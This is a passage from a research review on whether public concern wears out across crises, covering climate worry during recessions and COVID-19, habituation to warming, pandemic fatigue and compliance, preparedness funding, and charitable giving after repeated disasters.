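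The correlation with voting records doesn't prove that voters followed politicians' lead. Republicans won control of the House of Representatives in November 2010, between the two surveys, so some districts' voting records changed because voters had elected someone new. In those districts, opinion may have changed first. The panel data also couldn't rule out an effect of the national mood. Someone with a secure job in a prosperous town could still have been frightened by television news of the banks collapsing. If everyone reacted that way, the recession would have reduced concern by about the same amount everywhere, and comparing people it hurt more with people it hurt less would not reveal the drop.

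The European evidence gives more support to the economic explanation. In Climate Strategies' *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19*, the researcher Sem Duijndam describes an analysis of more than 155,000 survey responses from 28 countries between 2008 and 2017. Concern about climate change tended to fall in hard economic times, and a rise in unemployment could cause a strong decline in the short term. The popularity of right-wing populist parties, many of which were skeptical about climate change, was not strongly associated with concern at the national level. But a party's popularity is a cruder measure of political cues than the votes of a person's own representative.

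Political cues better explain the fall in Americans' belief in global warming, mainly because the panel data showed who had changed their minds. The recession does seem to have taken some of their attention. The decline in Google searches was Kahn and Kotchen's only result that held up when they controlled for events affecting the whole country. Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2020* (2020) reported that huge majorities of Americans believed the earth had been warming and considered it a significant threat, so the drop after 2008 did not lead to permanent indifference.

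### COVID-19 as a natural experiment

Duijndam thought the pandemic might shift worry away from the climate, as recessions seemed to have done. The pandemic was in some ways a better test of this than a recession, because the virus arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to climate politics, and frightened people directly as well as through its effects on the economy. Several groups of researchers also had surveys from just before it began.

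Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019. Of these, 1,858 answered the same questions again in June 2020, when the country had been under fairly strict lockdown for three months. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

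Respondents also had to say whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43 percent chose COVID-19 and 42 percent climate change. For the world as a whole, 33 percent chose COVID-19 and 55 percent climate change. The phrase "to the future" may have favored climate change, since many people expected the pandemic to end. Still, the answers suggest that the pandemic had not used up the public's concern for other threats. Pew Research Center's *Despite Pandemic, Many Europeans Still See Climate Change as Greatest Threat* found that many people in other European countries also continued to rank climate change first.

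Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell sharply. Evensen and colleagues collected about 124 million tweets posted from known locations in the UK. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of tweets from March 2019 to February 2020, but in only 0.064 percent from March to August 2020. The highest monthly share in the later period was below the lowest in the earlier one.

The added posts about the virus probably aren't the main reason for this drop in share. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 percent of the total. If people had posted those tweets on top of everything they were already posting, climate's share would have slipped from 0.145 to about 0.143 percent. People also wrote about lockdowns, masks and hospitals without using the word "covid", but the pandemic would have had to double the total number of tweets to halve climate's share by dilution alone.

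The climate movement was also unusually active in the year before the pandemic. School strikes, the protest group Extinction Rebellion and wildfires in Australia were in the news, and the British government made a legal commitment to net-zero emissions by 2050. Tweets about the climate might have declined from that level even without the pandemic. These events could also have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it, canceling out the effect. But people who had heard about the strikes, protests or fires were no more likely than others to have changed their view of how serious the problem was.

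The British survey measured how serious people thought climate change was and whether they thought it was real, but not how worried they felt. A person can still believe a problem is serious while worrying about it less. Research in the United States, Italy and China asked about worry directly. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. About 15,000 of the responses came from surveys that followed people in six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, which let the researchers compare each person's worry about the climate with their worry about COVID-19 at different times.

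When COVID-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried more about both. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about the climate. In the final version of the research, Sisco and colleagues reported more cautiously that attention to climate change decreased but worry did not. They confirmed this in a separate long-running American sample.

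In the news and Twitter data, attention to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic was affecting, also grew as attention to COVID-19 did. Climate change and terrorism lost attention because they had little to do with current events. A new crisis seems to draw attention to subjects that people connect with it, as the Iran war did with the Israel-Palestine conflict on Bluesky, and away from the rest.

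The best evidence that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic comes from Norway, but the decline was small. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, compared the answers of 7,998 Norwegians in January 2020, before the virus had reached the country, and January 2021. In the full samples for each year, which included people who took part only once, average worry fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5.

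The decline in climate worry among older Norwegians probably had some cause other than COVID-19 using up their worry, such as the end of the wave of protests in 2019. In a subsample of 2,065 people who answered questions about both the virus and the climate, Gregersen and colleagues found no sign that those who were more afraid of the virus, for themselves or for their families, had lost more worry about the climate. Norwegians born in 1980 or later showed no significant decline in climate worry, although they were no less worried about the virus than most older people were.

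But Norway had relatively few deaths from COVID-19, and most people were not very worried about catching it. A worse outbreak might have displaced more concern about climate change. The survey also asked about infection only in January 2021, after several waves, when some people may already have become numb to the virus. It would have missed the earlier fear of anyone who was terrified in April 2020 but had calmed down by winter.

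Worry about climate change seems to have risen across Europe as a whole. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) used nationally representative surveys from 28 countries and found a strong increase in concern between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise between 2020 and 2021. The increase was larger in countries where people had been less concerned. Respondents who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more concerned about climate change.

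### The case that worry fell too

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, disagreed with this reading. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes their analysis of nearly 19 million tweets. Tweets mentioning "climate change" fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. Because these are counts rather than shares, more tweets about the virus can't explain the fall. Twitter also had more users in 2021, and there were more hurricanes and wildfires to write about.

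This only adds to the evidence that attention is limited. But Smirnov and Hsieh also examined the emotions in the tweets. When COVID-19 cases and deaths increased, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. They therefore argued that the pool of worry was finite after all.

A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), extended the data to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It scored the tweets using three standard lists of emotional words and controlled for media coverage, disasters and the 2020 presidential election. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions again declined when COVID-19 surged. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

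This evidence is hard to interpret because different people tweet about climate change on different days. Suppose 100 people usually post about the climate, half of them anxiously and half with neutral links to the news. During a COVID-19 surge, 30 of the anxious ones post about hospitals instead. Anxious posts now make up 20 of the remaining 70, or 29 percent instead of 50. The average climate tweet has become calmer even though nobody has become less worried about the climate. Researchers would have to follow the same accounts, or ask their owners, to find out whether this happened.

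People also use Twitter partly to perform for others. During a week of mass deaths, someone might think it tasteless to post an angry message about flying, even if flying bothers them as much as ever. The surveys are therefore better evidence of worry, although people may exaggerate in those too.

The year 2021 is the hardest to reconcile with Smirnov and Hsieh's interpretation. By their own count, people posted less about climate change that year than in either of the previous two. Yet Gregersen and colleagues report that in surveys from the second half of 2021, worry about climate change reached a record high in several countries, including Norway. If worry had fallen along with the number of tweets, it should have been low. The weakening link between COVID-19 and climate tweets also suggests the virus was not the only reason people still posted so little.

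### How worry could spread between threats

The surveys suggest that worry about a virus sometimes adds to worry about the climate rather than displacing it. Psychologists use the term "affect generalization" when a feeling about one danger influences how people judge others. Someone who has spent the morning reading about ventilators may find everything a bit more threatening that afternoon, including a news story about melting ice.

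An experiment from the 2009 swine flu pandemic shows this effect on a small scale. In *Sneezing in times of a flu pandemic* (2010), Lee, Schwarz and colleagues had someone sneeze near passersby, then asked passersby about various risks. People who had just encountered the sneezer gave higher estimates of the average American's chances of catching a serious disease, but also of having a heart attack before the age of 50 and of dying from a crime or an accident, even though a sneeze contains no information about crime.

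People may also worry about both threats because they see them as alike. Bostrom and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, found that Americans judged the coronavirus and climate change to be similar in many ways. But Sisco and colleagues found that perceived similarity only partly explained the link between the two worries. Worry about terrorism also rose with COVID-19 cases, even though terrorism has little in common with a virus.

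A disaster could also teach people that the institutions they depend on can fail. The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that experiencing one large risk created by modern society makes people more aware of other such risks. On this view, someone who has seen empty supermarket shelves in a rich country may find it easier to imagine a failed harvest. This lesson could last for years, whereas a mood might pass within hours.

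The war in Ukraine provided a more extreme test. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the fall of 2023, about 19 months after Russia's full-scale invasion. More than half said the war had changed their lives completely, the highest answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Of this group, 56 percent were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44 percent of people who rated the war's impact at 5 or below. The difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, region and whether people lived in a city.

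People who rated the war's impact from 6 to 9, however, were not significantly more worried about the climate than those who rated it lower. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that perhaps only the most severe experiences shatter a person's sense that the world is safe. A more mundane explanation is that some people like to pick the end of any scale. They would answer 10 for the war and "very worried" for the climate, which would create a link between the two and a jump in worry at the top of the scale.

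The survey also took place during a drought and a few months after the destruction of a huge dam in southern Ukraine, so respondents may have had trouble separating damage done by the war from damage done by the climate. There is no comparable survey from before the invasion to show whether the worst-affected people were already more worried. The result therefore can't prove that war increases worry about the climate, but it is evidence against the idea that a severe enough crisis stops people worrying about anything else. However, the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025) cites research in which climate worry decreased during armed conflict.

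The same doubt about anxious people applies to much of the COVID-19 evidence. Some people worry about everything, and in a single survey they will make any two fears appear related. The comparison by Sisco and colleagues is more convincing because it measures changes within each person, so lifelong worriers don't distort it. It still can't rule out that something else, such as a bad month at work, made a person more worried about both the pandemic and climate change.

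Even when worry spreads from one risk to others, people still prioritize some risks over others. Lee, Schwarz and colleagues also had an interviewer cough and sneeze during a survey about how the federal government should spend $1.3 billion. Although the sneezing had made the world seem more dangerous in general, people in those interviews were more likely to prefer flu vaccines to the creation of green jobs.

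Experiments on climate policy suggest the same thing. Gregersen and colleagues describe one by Bostrom's group in which people tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on, climate change or the virus. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression were less supportive of climate policies than those who read only about the climate. Both results could occur without anyone becoming less worried, because reading about a problem may simply remind people of the reasons to act on it. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite an experiment in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action, so the effect does not always occur.

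For climate campaigners, then, a new crisis is mostly a problem of timing. Their supporters are probably as worried as before, but they are busy with something else and may be less inclined to put the climate first if a politician asks them to choose. This hurts campaigners while it lasts, particularly if a vote or summit falls during the crisis, but it is much easier to recover from than exhaustion.

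### Getting used to warmer weather

Recessions and pandemics compete with climate change for attention. Habituation would reduce attention to it even in years without such crises, because each year's weather differs so little from the last. People experience a hot week rather than the global average temperature, and whether they find that week unusual depends on what they remember as normal.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore et al. (2019) estimated how long past temperatures shape people's idea of normal weather. They compared how much people in different places tweeted about the weather with the temperatures those places had had in recent years. People commented less on extreme temperatures after experiencing them repeatedly. On average, people base their idea of normal weather on just the past two to eight years (Kerlin,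 2019).

A simple calculation shows how such a short memory can hide gradual warming. Suppose a town warms steadily by 0.03°C a year, and residents compare each year with the average of the previous five. The middle of those five years is three years earlier, so each year will seem 3 × 0.03 = 0.09°C warmer than normal, which is too little to feel. After fifty years the town will be 1.5°C warmer than at the start, but still only 0.09°C warmer than residents remember. With an eight-year memory, the difference would also stay constant, at about 0.14°C.

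Moving the baseline also makes ordinary cold seem unusual. Climate Central (2019) applied the findings to the winter that had just ended in the United States. In 159 of 239 places, people who judged by recent years would have perceived more cold weeks than there were by the historical record. In Hartford, Connecticut, more than half of the winter would have seemed colder than it was. A winter that was mild by historical standards could therefore feel like evidence against global warming.

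The researchers also looked at the mood of the tweets. According to UC Davis, where Moore works, people who had repeatedly experienced extreme temperatures tweeted less about the weather, but their tweets on other subjects were still more negative than usual during extreme heat or cold. Moore called this a true "boiling-frog effect", after the fable of a frog that stays in a pot of water because the water heats too slowly for it to notice.

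These people evidently noticed the heat but stopped finding it worth mentioning, so the frog is not quite the right comparison. This is good evidence of habituation in attention, because the researchers could relate the weaker response to repeated exposure without needing a rival crisis to explain it. It is much weaker evidence about climate change as a public issue, because, as Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out, the study does not show whether the loss of surprise affects what people think about the climate. Those views have many sources, including politics, and someone can find a warm February unremarkable and still be very worried about the next fifty years.

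If slow change is hard to notice, it may help to show people something that either happens or doesn't. Liu, Dubey and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures over the years, while others saw a record of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both displays reflected equivalent warming, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was moderate, at 0.4 of a standard deviation, and appeared in several experiments with 799 participants in total.

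Further experiments suggested why. A slow rise is easy to miss on a graph of fluctuating temperatures. When a lake that used to freeze most winters hardly ever does, the change looks sudden, even though the warming was gradual. The researchers described this as an illusion, but residents who can no longer skate have lost something that a small change in average temperature doesn't convey.

The experiments measured people's judgments right after they saw the graph, so they don't show how long the impression lasts. Moore's findings suggest that people living beside the lake might notice the change less than people who see it on a graph. After eight winters without ice, residents would have little reason to find the ninth strange. The graph works partly because it shows earlier decades that people no longer use for comparison.

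Years of gradual warming and repeated warnings have not worn down concern about climate change in the United States. In March 2025 Gallup found that 48 percent of Americans expected global warming to pose a serious threat to them or their way of life during their lifetimes. This was the highest share since Gallup began asking the question in 1997, a period that included the recession, the pandemic and many climate summits. More Americans may have come to see the damage as close at hand, which would hide some habituation among the rest. But if Americans were generally tiring of the subject, the figure should have been falling.

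## Fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change but did not make people worry about it much less. People could also tire of the pandemic itself. For well over a year, governments asked them to follow the latest guidance, keep their distance from one another and wear masks, and researchers in many countries repeatedly surveyed them about whether they were doing so. The pandemic is therefore a good test of how people respond to constant appeals to act during one long crisis.

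### The British dispute over "behavioural fatigue"

British officials worried about fatigue before the country locked down. Harvey (2020) quotes two of them in *Behavioral Fatigue*. On 9 March 2020, the day Italy went into lockdown, the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that "if we go too early, people will understandably get fatigued". Three days later the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said that people told to stay at home too soon would get fed up just when the government most needed them there. On this view, the public's patience was limited, and the government should save it for the peak of the epidemic.

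The government also held back because the virus would spread less easily once about 60 percent of the population had caught it. That argument became untenable when modelers estimated that this many infections would kill about 250,000 people. The government changed its policy on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

There was little evidence for the argument about fatigue. On 13 March the government's scientific advisory group noted some evidence that people find quarantine harder to comply with the longer it lasts, but called it "not strong". The group had no comparable evidence about social distancing. By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence or reconsider. They added that carrying on as normal could make the danger seem less urgent and so make people slower to change even simple habits such as washing their hands.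 According to *The UK COVID-19 Response*, they objected to postponing a potentially life-saving measure because of an intuition, not to using psychology in policy.

The government never produced the evidence, and no adviser admitted introducing the idea. One anonymous official traced it to Whitty's experience of patients who don't finish their prescriptions. Others suspected that ministers had made it up afterwards to justify a delay they wanted for political reasons.

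Harvey, who had signed the letter, looked for evidence from earlier epidemics. During the 2009 swine flu epidemic, people in Hong Kong gradually did less social distancing, but they had also become less worried about catching the disease. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, some Canadians stayed in quarantine longer than they had to, and nurses who had spent longer in quarantine avoided contact more the following year. Harvey concluded that behavioural fatigue "is not a real phenomenon". That conclusion is too strong, because a handful of studies of other diseases could show only that nobody knew how people would react to a long lockdown.

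The delay probably led to many deaths, whatever the reason for it. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 20,000 lives. Britain's public inquiry reached a similar figure in November 2025, about 23,000 fewer deaths in England (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*). The inquiry's chair, Hallett, also concluded in *Module 2 Report* that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) complain in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that the inquiry treated behavioural fatigue as scientific advice that turned out to be wrong, without examining why officials had accepted it so readily.

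### Distancing fell while mask wearing rose

People became less careful over the following months, but only in some ways. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with mobile-phone data from 124. It compared the first 30 days after each country introduced compulsory measures with later periods in 2020, and adjusted for how strict the rules were. Without that adjustment, going to a restaurant after restaurants reopened would look like a drop in compliance.

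In the surveys, social distancing fell by 15 percent over about five months. The fall looks larger in the phone data. People spent roughly 15 percent more time at home in the first month than before the pandemic. Five to six months later, at equal levels of restriction, 44 percent of that increase had disappeared. Distancing recovered slightly toward the end of the year. Mask wearing rose throughout, and by the eighth month it was almost one point higher on a five-point scale, after adjusting for mask rules.

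Americans changed in much the same way during 2020, according to ContagionLive's *Drop in Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Reflects Pandemic Fatigue*.

| What Americans said they did | Spring 2020 | Fall 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at home except for essential activities or exercise | 79.6% | 41.1% |
| Had no close contact with people outside their household | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Had no visitors | 80.3% | 57.6% |
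| Avoided eating at restaurants | 87.3% | 65.8% |
| Wore a face covering | 39.2% | 88.6% |

These figures don't account for many states having relaxed their rules by the fall, so they overstate the drop in people's willingness to comply. Masks were also scarce in the spring, which may explain some of the later rise in their use. Still, so many people probably wouldn't have started wearing masks if they had simply stopped listening to warnings about the virus. They seem to have given up the more burdensome precautions and kept the easier ones. People can get used to wearing a mask, as they did to seatbelts, but each additional month without seeing friends may be harder than the last.

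Petherick and colleagues considered several explanations besides fatigue. Distancing fell more in rich countries than in poor ones, and the unemployed were much like everyone else, which is evidence against the idea that people could no longer afford to stay at home. Adjusting for trends in deaths, online searches about COVID-19 and the weather reduced the fall in the survey data only from 15 to 12 percent. This weakens the explanation that the virus seemed less dangerous, but doesn't rule it out, because people may also have learned how to go out more safely, which death rates wouldn't reflect. Governments may also have enforced the rules less strictly, but there was no good data on that.

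Most of the recovery late in the year was probably a response to the second wave. The autumn brought more deaths and colder weather in much of the world, and once Petherick and colleagues adjusted for such changes, the recovery in the survey data shrank from 18 percent of the earlier fall to 5 percent. Some of it could still be a sign of fatigue. Harvey had argued that if behavioural fatigue resembles muscle fatigue, people should recover after a rest, and many countries had relaxed their restrictions over the summer.

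Trust in other people also mattered. After adjusting for the rules, visits to shops and places of recreation rose from the first month by at most about 15 percentage points in countries where people tend to trust strangers, compared with 24 points in less trusting countries. Trust in institutions made little difference. Staying at home does little good if nobody else does it, so people may have kept it up longer where they believed others would.

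### The pandemic fatigue scale

A fall in distancing is only indirect evidence of fatigue, because it doesn't show how anyone felt. Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, tried to measure the feeling. They defined it as a gradually emerging weariness with protective behavior, including keeping up with information about the pandemic, and a loss of motivation for it. By this definition, someone who gave up distancing after weeks because they were exhausted would be fatigued, but someone who never distanced because they didn't believe in it would not.

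To build the scale, the researchers wrote a pool of candidate statements and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together. They kept six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three of them, such as "I am sick of hearing about COVID-19," measure *information fatigue*. The other three, such as "I am losing my spirit to fight against COVID-19," measure *behavioral fatigue*. The researchers then checked that the answers were consistent with one another and that the scale worked in a reasonably similar way in Denmark and Germany.

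Between October 2020 and September 2021, fatigue rose during the winter in both countries and fell as the pandemic eased. The scale therefore seems to have measured something temporary. Younger people were more fatigued, and people who trusted institutions were considerably less so. People who worried more about what the pandemic might do to their lives and to society were more fatigued, while those who felt more threatened by the virus itself were less fatigued.

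The scale was better at predicting whether people followed the news about the pandemic than whether they took precautions. Differences in fatigue accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in how much Danes kept themselves informed, compared with 4 percent for distancing and less than 1 percent for wearing masks. In Germany the figures were about 12, 10 and 5 percent. The link between fatigue and keeping informed is partly circular, since half of the scale's statements are about being tired of hearing about COVID-19.

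Lilleholt and colleagues also surveyed some Danes repeatedly. When a person became more fatigued, they followed the news slightly less and were slightly less careful about hygiene, but their distancing and mask wearing did not change significantly. Much of the link between fatigue and distancing may therefore reflect lasting differences between people. For example, people who distrust the authorities may both report more fatigue and comply less.

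An experiment with 1,584 Americans gives some evidence that demotivation affects people's plans. Some participants wrote about things that had recently motivated them to take precautions, and others about things that had demotivated them. The demotivated group scored higher on the fatigue scale (3.55 against 3.08) and had weaker intentions to take precautions (5.65 against 5.94). But people who have just listed reasons not to wear a mask might be less inclined to wear one without being any more tired. The exercise also took only a few minutes, so it could not reproduce exhaustion that builds over months.

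### Tired of the government

*Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues, 2022) examines whether fatigue also turned people against their governments, using 49,116 survey responses collected in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. The surveys measured fatigue by asking people how strongly they agreed that they couldn't keep up with the restrictions for much longer.

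Fatigue rose by about 6 points on a 100-point scale every six months, after adjusting for deaths and the strictness of the rules. Tightening the rules by about a quarter of the range of a standard index of government restrictions raised it by roughly 3 more points. Fatigue fell by about 2 points when more people were dying, apparently because the rules felt less tiring when the reason for them was obvious.

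The slow increase counts against the British argument for delay. If fatigue rises 6 points every six months, a week's delay would avoid about a quarter of a point. If infections double every four days, the same delay more than triples them. Fatigue may have grown faster in spring 2020, before these surveys began, since distancing fell most steeply in the early months, but it would have had to grow many times faster to justify waiting.

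The most fatigued people were much more discontented than the least fatigued. On 100-point measures, they scored about 40 points higher on opposition to COVID-19 restrictions, 28 on support for protests, 29 on belief in a conspiracy about the virus and 14 on distrust of the government. However, fatigue did not make people want a strong leader.

Some of this association was due to the kind of people who became fatigued. Jørgensen and colleagues interviewed some respondents more than once, which let them compare each person with their earlier self. In this comparison, going from the lowest to the highest level of fatigue predicted an increase of 12 points in opposition to restrictions and 9 in support for protests, but only 4 in distrust and 3 in conspiracy beliefs. These effects are between a tenth and a third as large as the differences between people, but they are more persuasive because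 a person's lasting dislike of the government can't explain them. However, the fatigue question doesn't clearly separate people who can't keep following the restrictions from people who have decided not to, and the second group would naturally oppose the restrictions too.

People's frustration seems to have been mostly with the authorities. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* found that people in four democracies became less supportive of the political system when the pandemic burdened them more, but their solidarity with other people did not decline.

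### Did most people keep complying?

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury, who advised the British government, thought the idea of pandemic fatigue was misleading. In *Pandemic fatigue?*, published in January 2021, they pointed out that about 90 percent or more of people in Britain were following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. People greatly overestimated how often others broke the rules, probably because the news covered violations such as house parties rather than people staying at home.

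Self-isolation was the big exception. Only about 18 percent of people who were infected, or had been in contact with someone who was, isolated properly. Reicher and Drury blamed a lack of means, since someone who can't afford to miss work or who shares a small apartment may be unable to isolate even if they want to. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were as motivated to stay in as the richest, but they were six times as likely to go out and only a third as likely to self-isolate. In New York, which offered money, food and hotel rooms, as many as 95 percent isolated, though that figure comes partly from an adviser to the mayor.

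Compliance can remain high despite the decline that Petherick and colleagues found. Suppose everyone always avoids gatherings in April and usually avoids them in September. The average on a five-point scale falls from 5 to 4, or by 20 percent, but everyone is still complying most of the time. Reicher and Drury were right that the British public had not given up, but a small lapse by nearly everyone can still spread a virus. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a British survey with a similar pattern in opinion, in which people continued to support all the measures during the first year, but less strongly.

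A lack of means explains the differences in compliance between groups better than it explains why compliance fell. The gap between rich and poor in Britain existed in the first lockdown, before people had much time to get tired. Poor countries also started with lower adherence, but it then fell less than in rich countries, where more people could presumably afford to stay at home. Money and space were probably the main obstacles to self-isolation. When people stopped avoiding friends and family after months of doing so, it seems likely that they were somewhat weary and also judged that the risk no longer justified the sacrifice.

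### Panic and neglect

Once a pandemic ends, fatigue with masks and lockdowns may matter less than a loss of interest in the next pandemic. Public health specialists describe preparedness as a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back afterwards. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funding. By early 2018 the money was running out, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was preparing to scale back its epidemic prevention work in 39 of 49 countries.

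COVID-19 killed far more people in rich countries than Ebola had, yet preparedness was still hard to fund. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on defenses against future pandemics, and in March 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress approved neither plan. Also in March 2022, weeks after deaths from the Omicron variant peaked, Congress dropped $15.6 billion for the current pandemic from a spending bill. The immediate reason was a dispute over whether to pay for it with relief money already promised to the states. The decision was therefore not simply a loss of interest, but legislators could drop the money without much political risk.

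International funding followed a similar course. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help fill the gap, had raised about $2 billion by 2024, roughly a fifth of one year's shortfall. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, asked for $3.5 billion and received pledges of about $1.5 billion at its funding summit in March 2022.

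Diplomats kept working on pandemic preparedness for longer. In December 2021 the WHO's member states agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They missed their deadline of May 2024 but adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The agreement commits countries to improve prevention and surveillance and aims to give poorer countries faster access to vaccines and treatments. It doesn't give the WHO the power to order lockdowns.

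The agreement is not yet law anywhere. Before it can open for signature, countries must adopt an annex on how they will share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them, such as vaccines. They planned to finish the annex by May 2026 and were still negotiating that year. Once the agreement opens for signature, 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect. The United States left the talks in early 2025, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. The hardest disagreement is over what poorer countries should get in return for sharing samples, a conflict that would exist even if everyone were paying full attention.

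The public seems to have lost interest before the press or governments did. UnHerd (2021) reported on a survey of more than 2,500 adults by the charity Sense about Science, in which the share who were "very aware" of the COVID-19 rules and guidance fell from 50 percent in the first six months of the pandemic to 29 percent by December 2021. By then, Omicron had put the virus back in the headlines, and governments were just beginning to negotiate the treaty. Congress dropped its funding three months later.

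This order applies to the pandemic people were living through. Following the latest rules is different from caring whether the world is ready for another virus, and most people may never have paid much attention to that readiness. If so, they had little interest to lose, and governments that neglected preparedness faced little pressure to change.

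## Giving after repeated disasters

Aid charities ask the same public for money after each emergency, so their records can show whether generosity runs out. Donations are also a good measure of engagement because they cost people money and don't depend on how caring people say they are.

When donations fall short, fundraisers and journalists often blame "compassion fatigue", which can mean at least three different things. People may give less because they have already given to something else. They may feel less, and so give less, as the number of victims rises. Or news editors may stop covering one disaster to cover another, so the public hardly hears about the first. Only the first explanation describes fatigue, because a huge death toll or a crowded news day can reduce donations even when there was no earlier disaster.

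### Does one gift replace another?

If people set aside a fixed sum for charity each year, a disaster will change where the money goes but not how much they give. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, tested this using the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person in the United States between 2002 and 2017. Tornadoes suit this test because they are hard to predict and damage a small area, so most people in an affected state hear about the destruction without suffering it.

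The two economists used tax records to measure donations to all charities from each ZIP code. They looked at places in the same state as a deadly tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, and compared giving there that year with giving in other years and in places that had no such tornado. Donations rose by about $2.2 million for each person killed. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about $0.1 million to $4.3 million, but if donors had fixed budgets for charity, total donations would not have risen.

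Some causes could still have received less even though total giving rose. Charities in the donors' neighborhoods were the most likely to lose donations, but Deryugina and Marx found no significant fall in what these charities received. In an earlier draft, they ruled out a loss of more than about 16 cents for every extra dollar given.

The tax records cover only the roughly 30 percent of households that itemized their deductions. These households tend to be richer, and poorer ones may be less able to afford an additional gift. But itemized gifts make up about 84 percent of the money individuals donate. In many laboratory experiments, people do give less to one charity in order to give more to another. That may be partly because participants are dividing a fixed sum from the experimenter, such as $10, while donors at home can give more by spending less on something else.

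Daily donation records can show whether people who give to a disaster in May cut back in June, which annual totals can't. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses daily records from 107,559 people in Britain who gave through special charity accounts. They made 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. In that period, the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which raises money jointly for big British aid charities, launched six national appeals on television and radio. The researchers compared giving in the 20 weeks after each appeal began with giving at other times, adjusting for the season, public holidays and similar patterns.

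In the first five weeks, donations to the DEC and its 13 member charities ran at nearly five times their usual level, then returned to normal without dipping below it. Donations to all other charities also rose by about 10 percent, then fell below normal for several weeks. Over the full 20 weeks, the other charities received about as much as they would have anyway, and total giving was almost 7 percent higher. If the disaster money had come entirely from other charities, their income would have fallen by about 4.5 percent, and the data ruled out a drop that large. Health charities did lose about 5 percent, however, so there was some displacement within the overall result.

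The rise in giving to other charities came only from people who also gave to disaster relief, and it lasted for a few weeks after their disaster gifts. Some of them probably made several gifts at the same time, but most of the extra gifts were on different days.

These donors were unusually committed, giving an average of £279 a month in 2010, compared with £33 among donors in a random survey of the British population, according to Scharf and colleagues. They couldn't take money back from their accounts, so some of the extra giving may have come from savings that would have reached a charity eventually.

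### Does giving fall from one disaster to the next?

A person could increase their total giving after one earthquake and still be less moved by the fifth. Scharf and colleagues' separate results for five of the appeals are therefore closer to a test of fatigue. The table converts these results into approximate changes in donations to the DEC and its members. It omits the October 2009 Sumatra appeal because the Haiti appeal began before the 20 weeks for Sumatra were over.

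| Appeal | Launched | First five weeks, compared with normal | Whole 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | January 2010 | 10 times | 83% higher |
| Pakistan | August 2010 | 7 times | 135% higher |
| East Africa | July 2011 | 7 times | 102% higher |
| Syria | March 2013 | 3 times | 32% higher |
| Philippines | November 2013 | 6 times | 69% higher |

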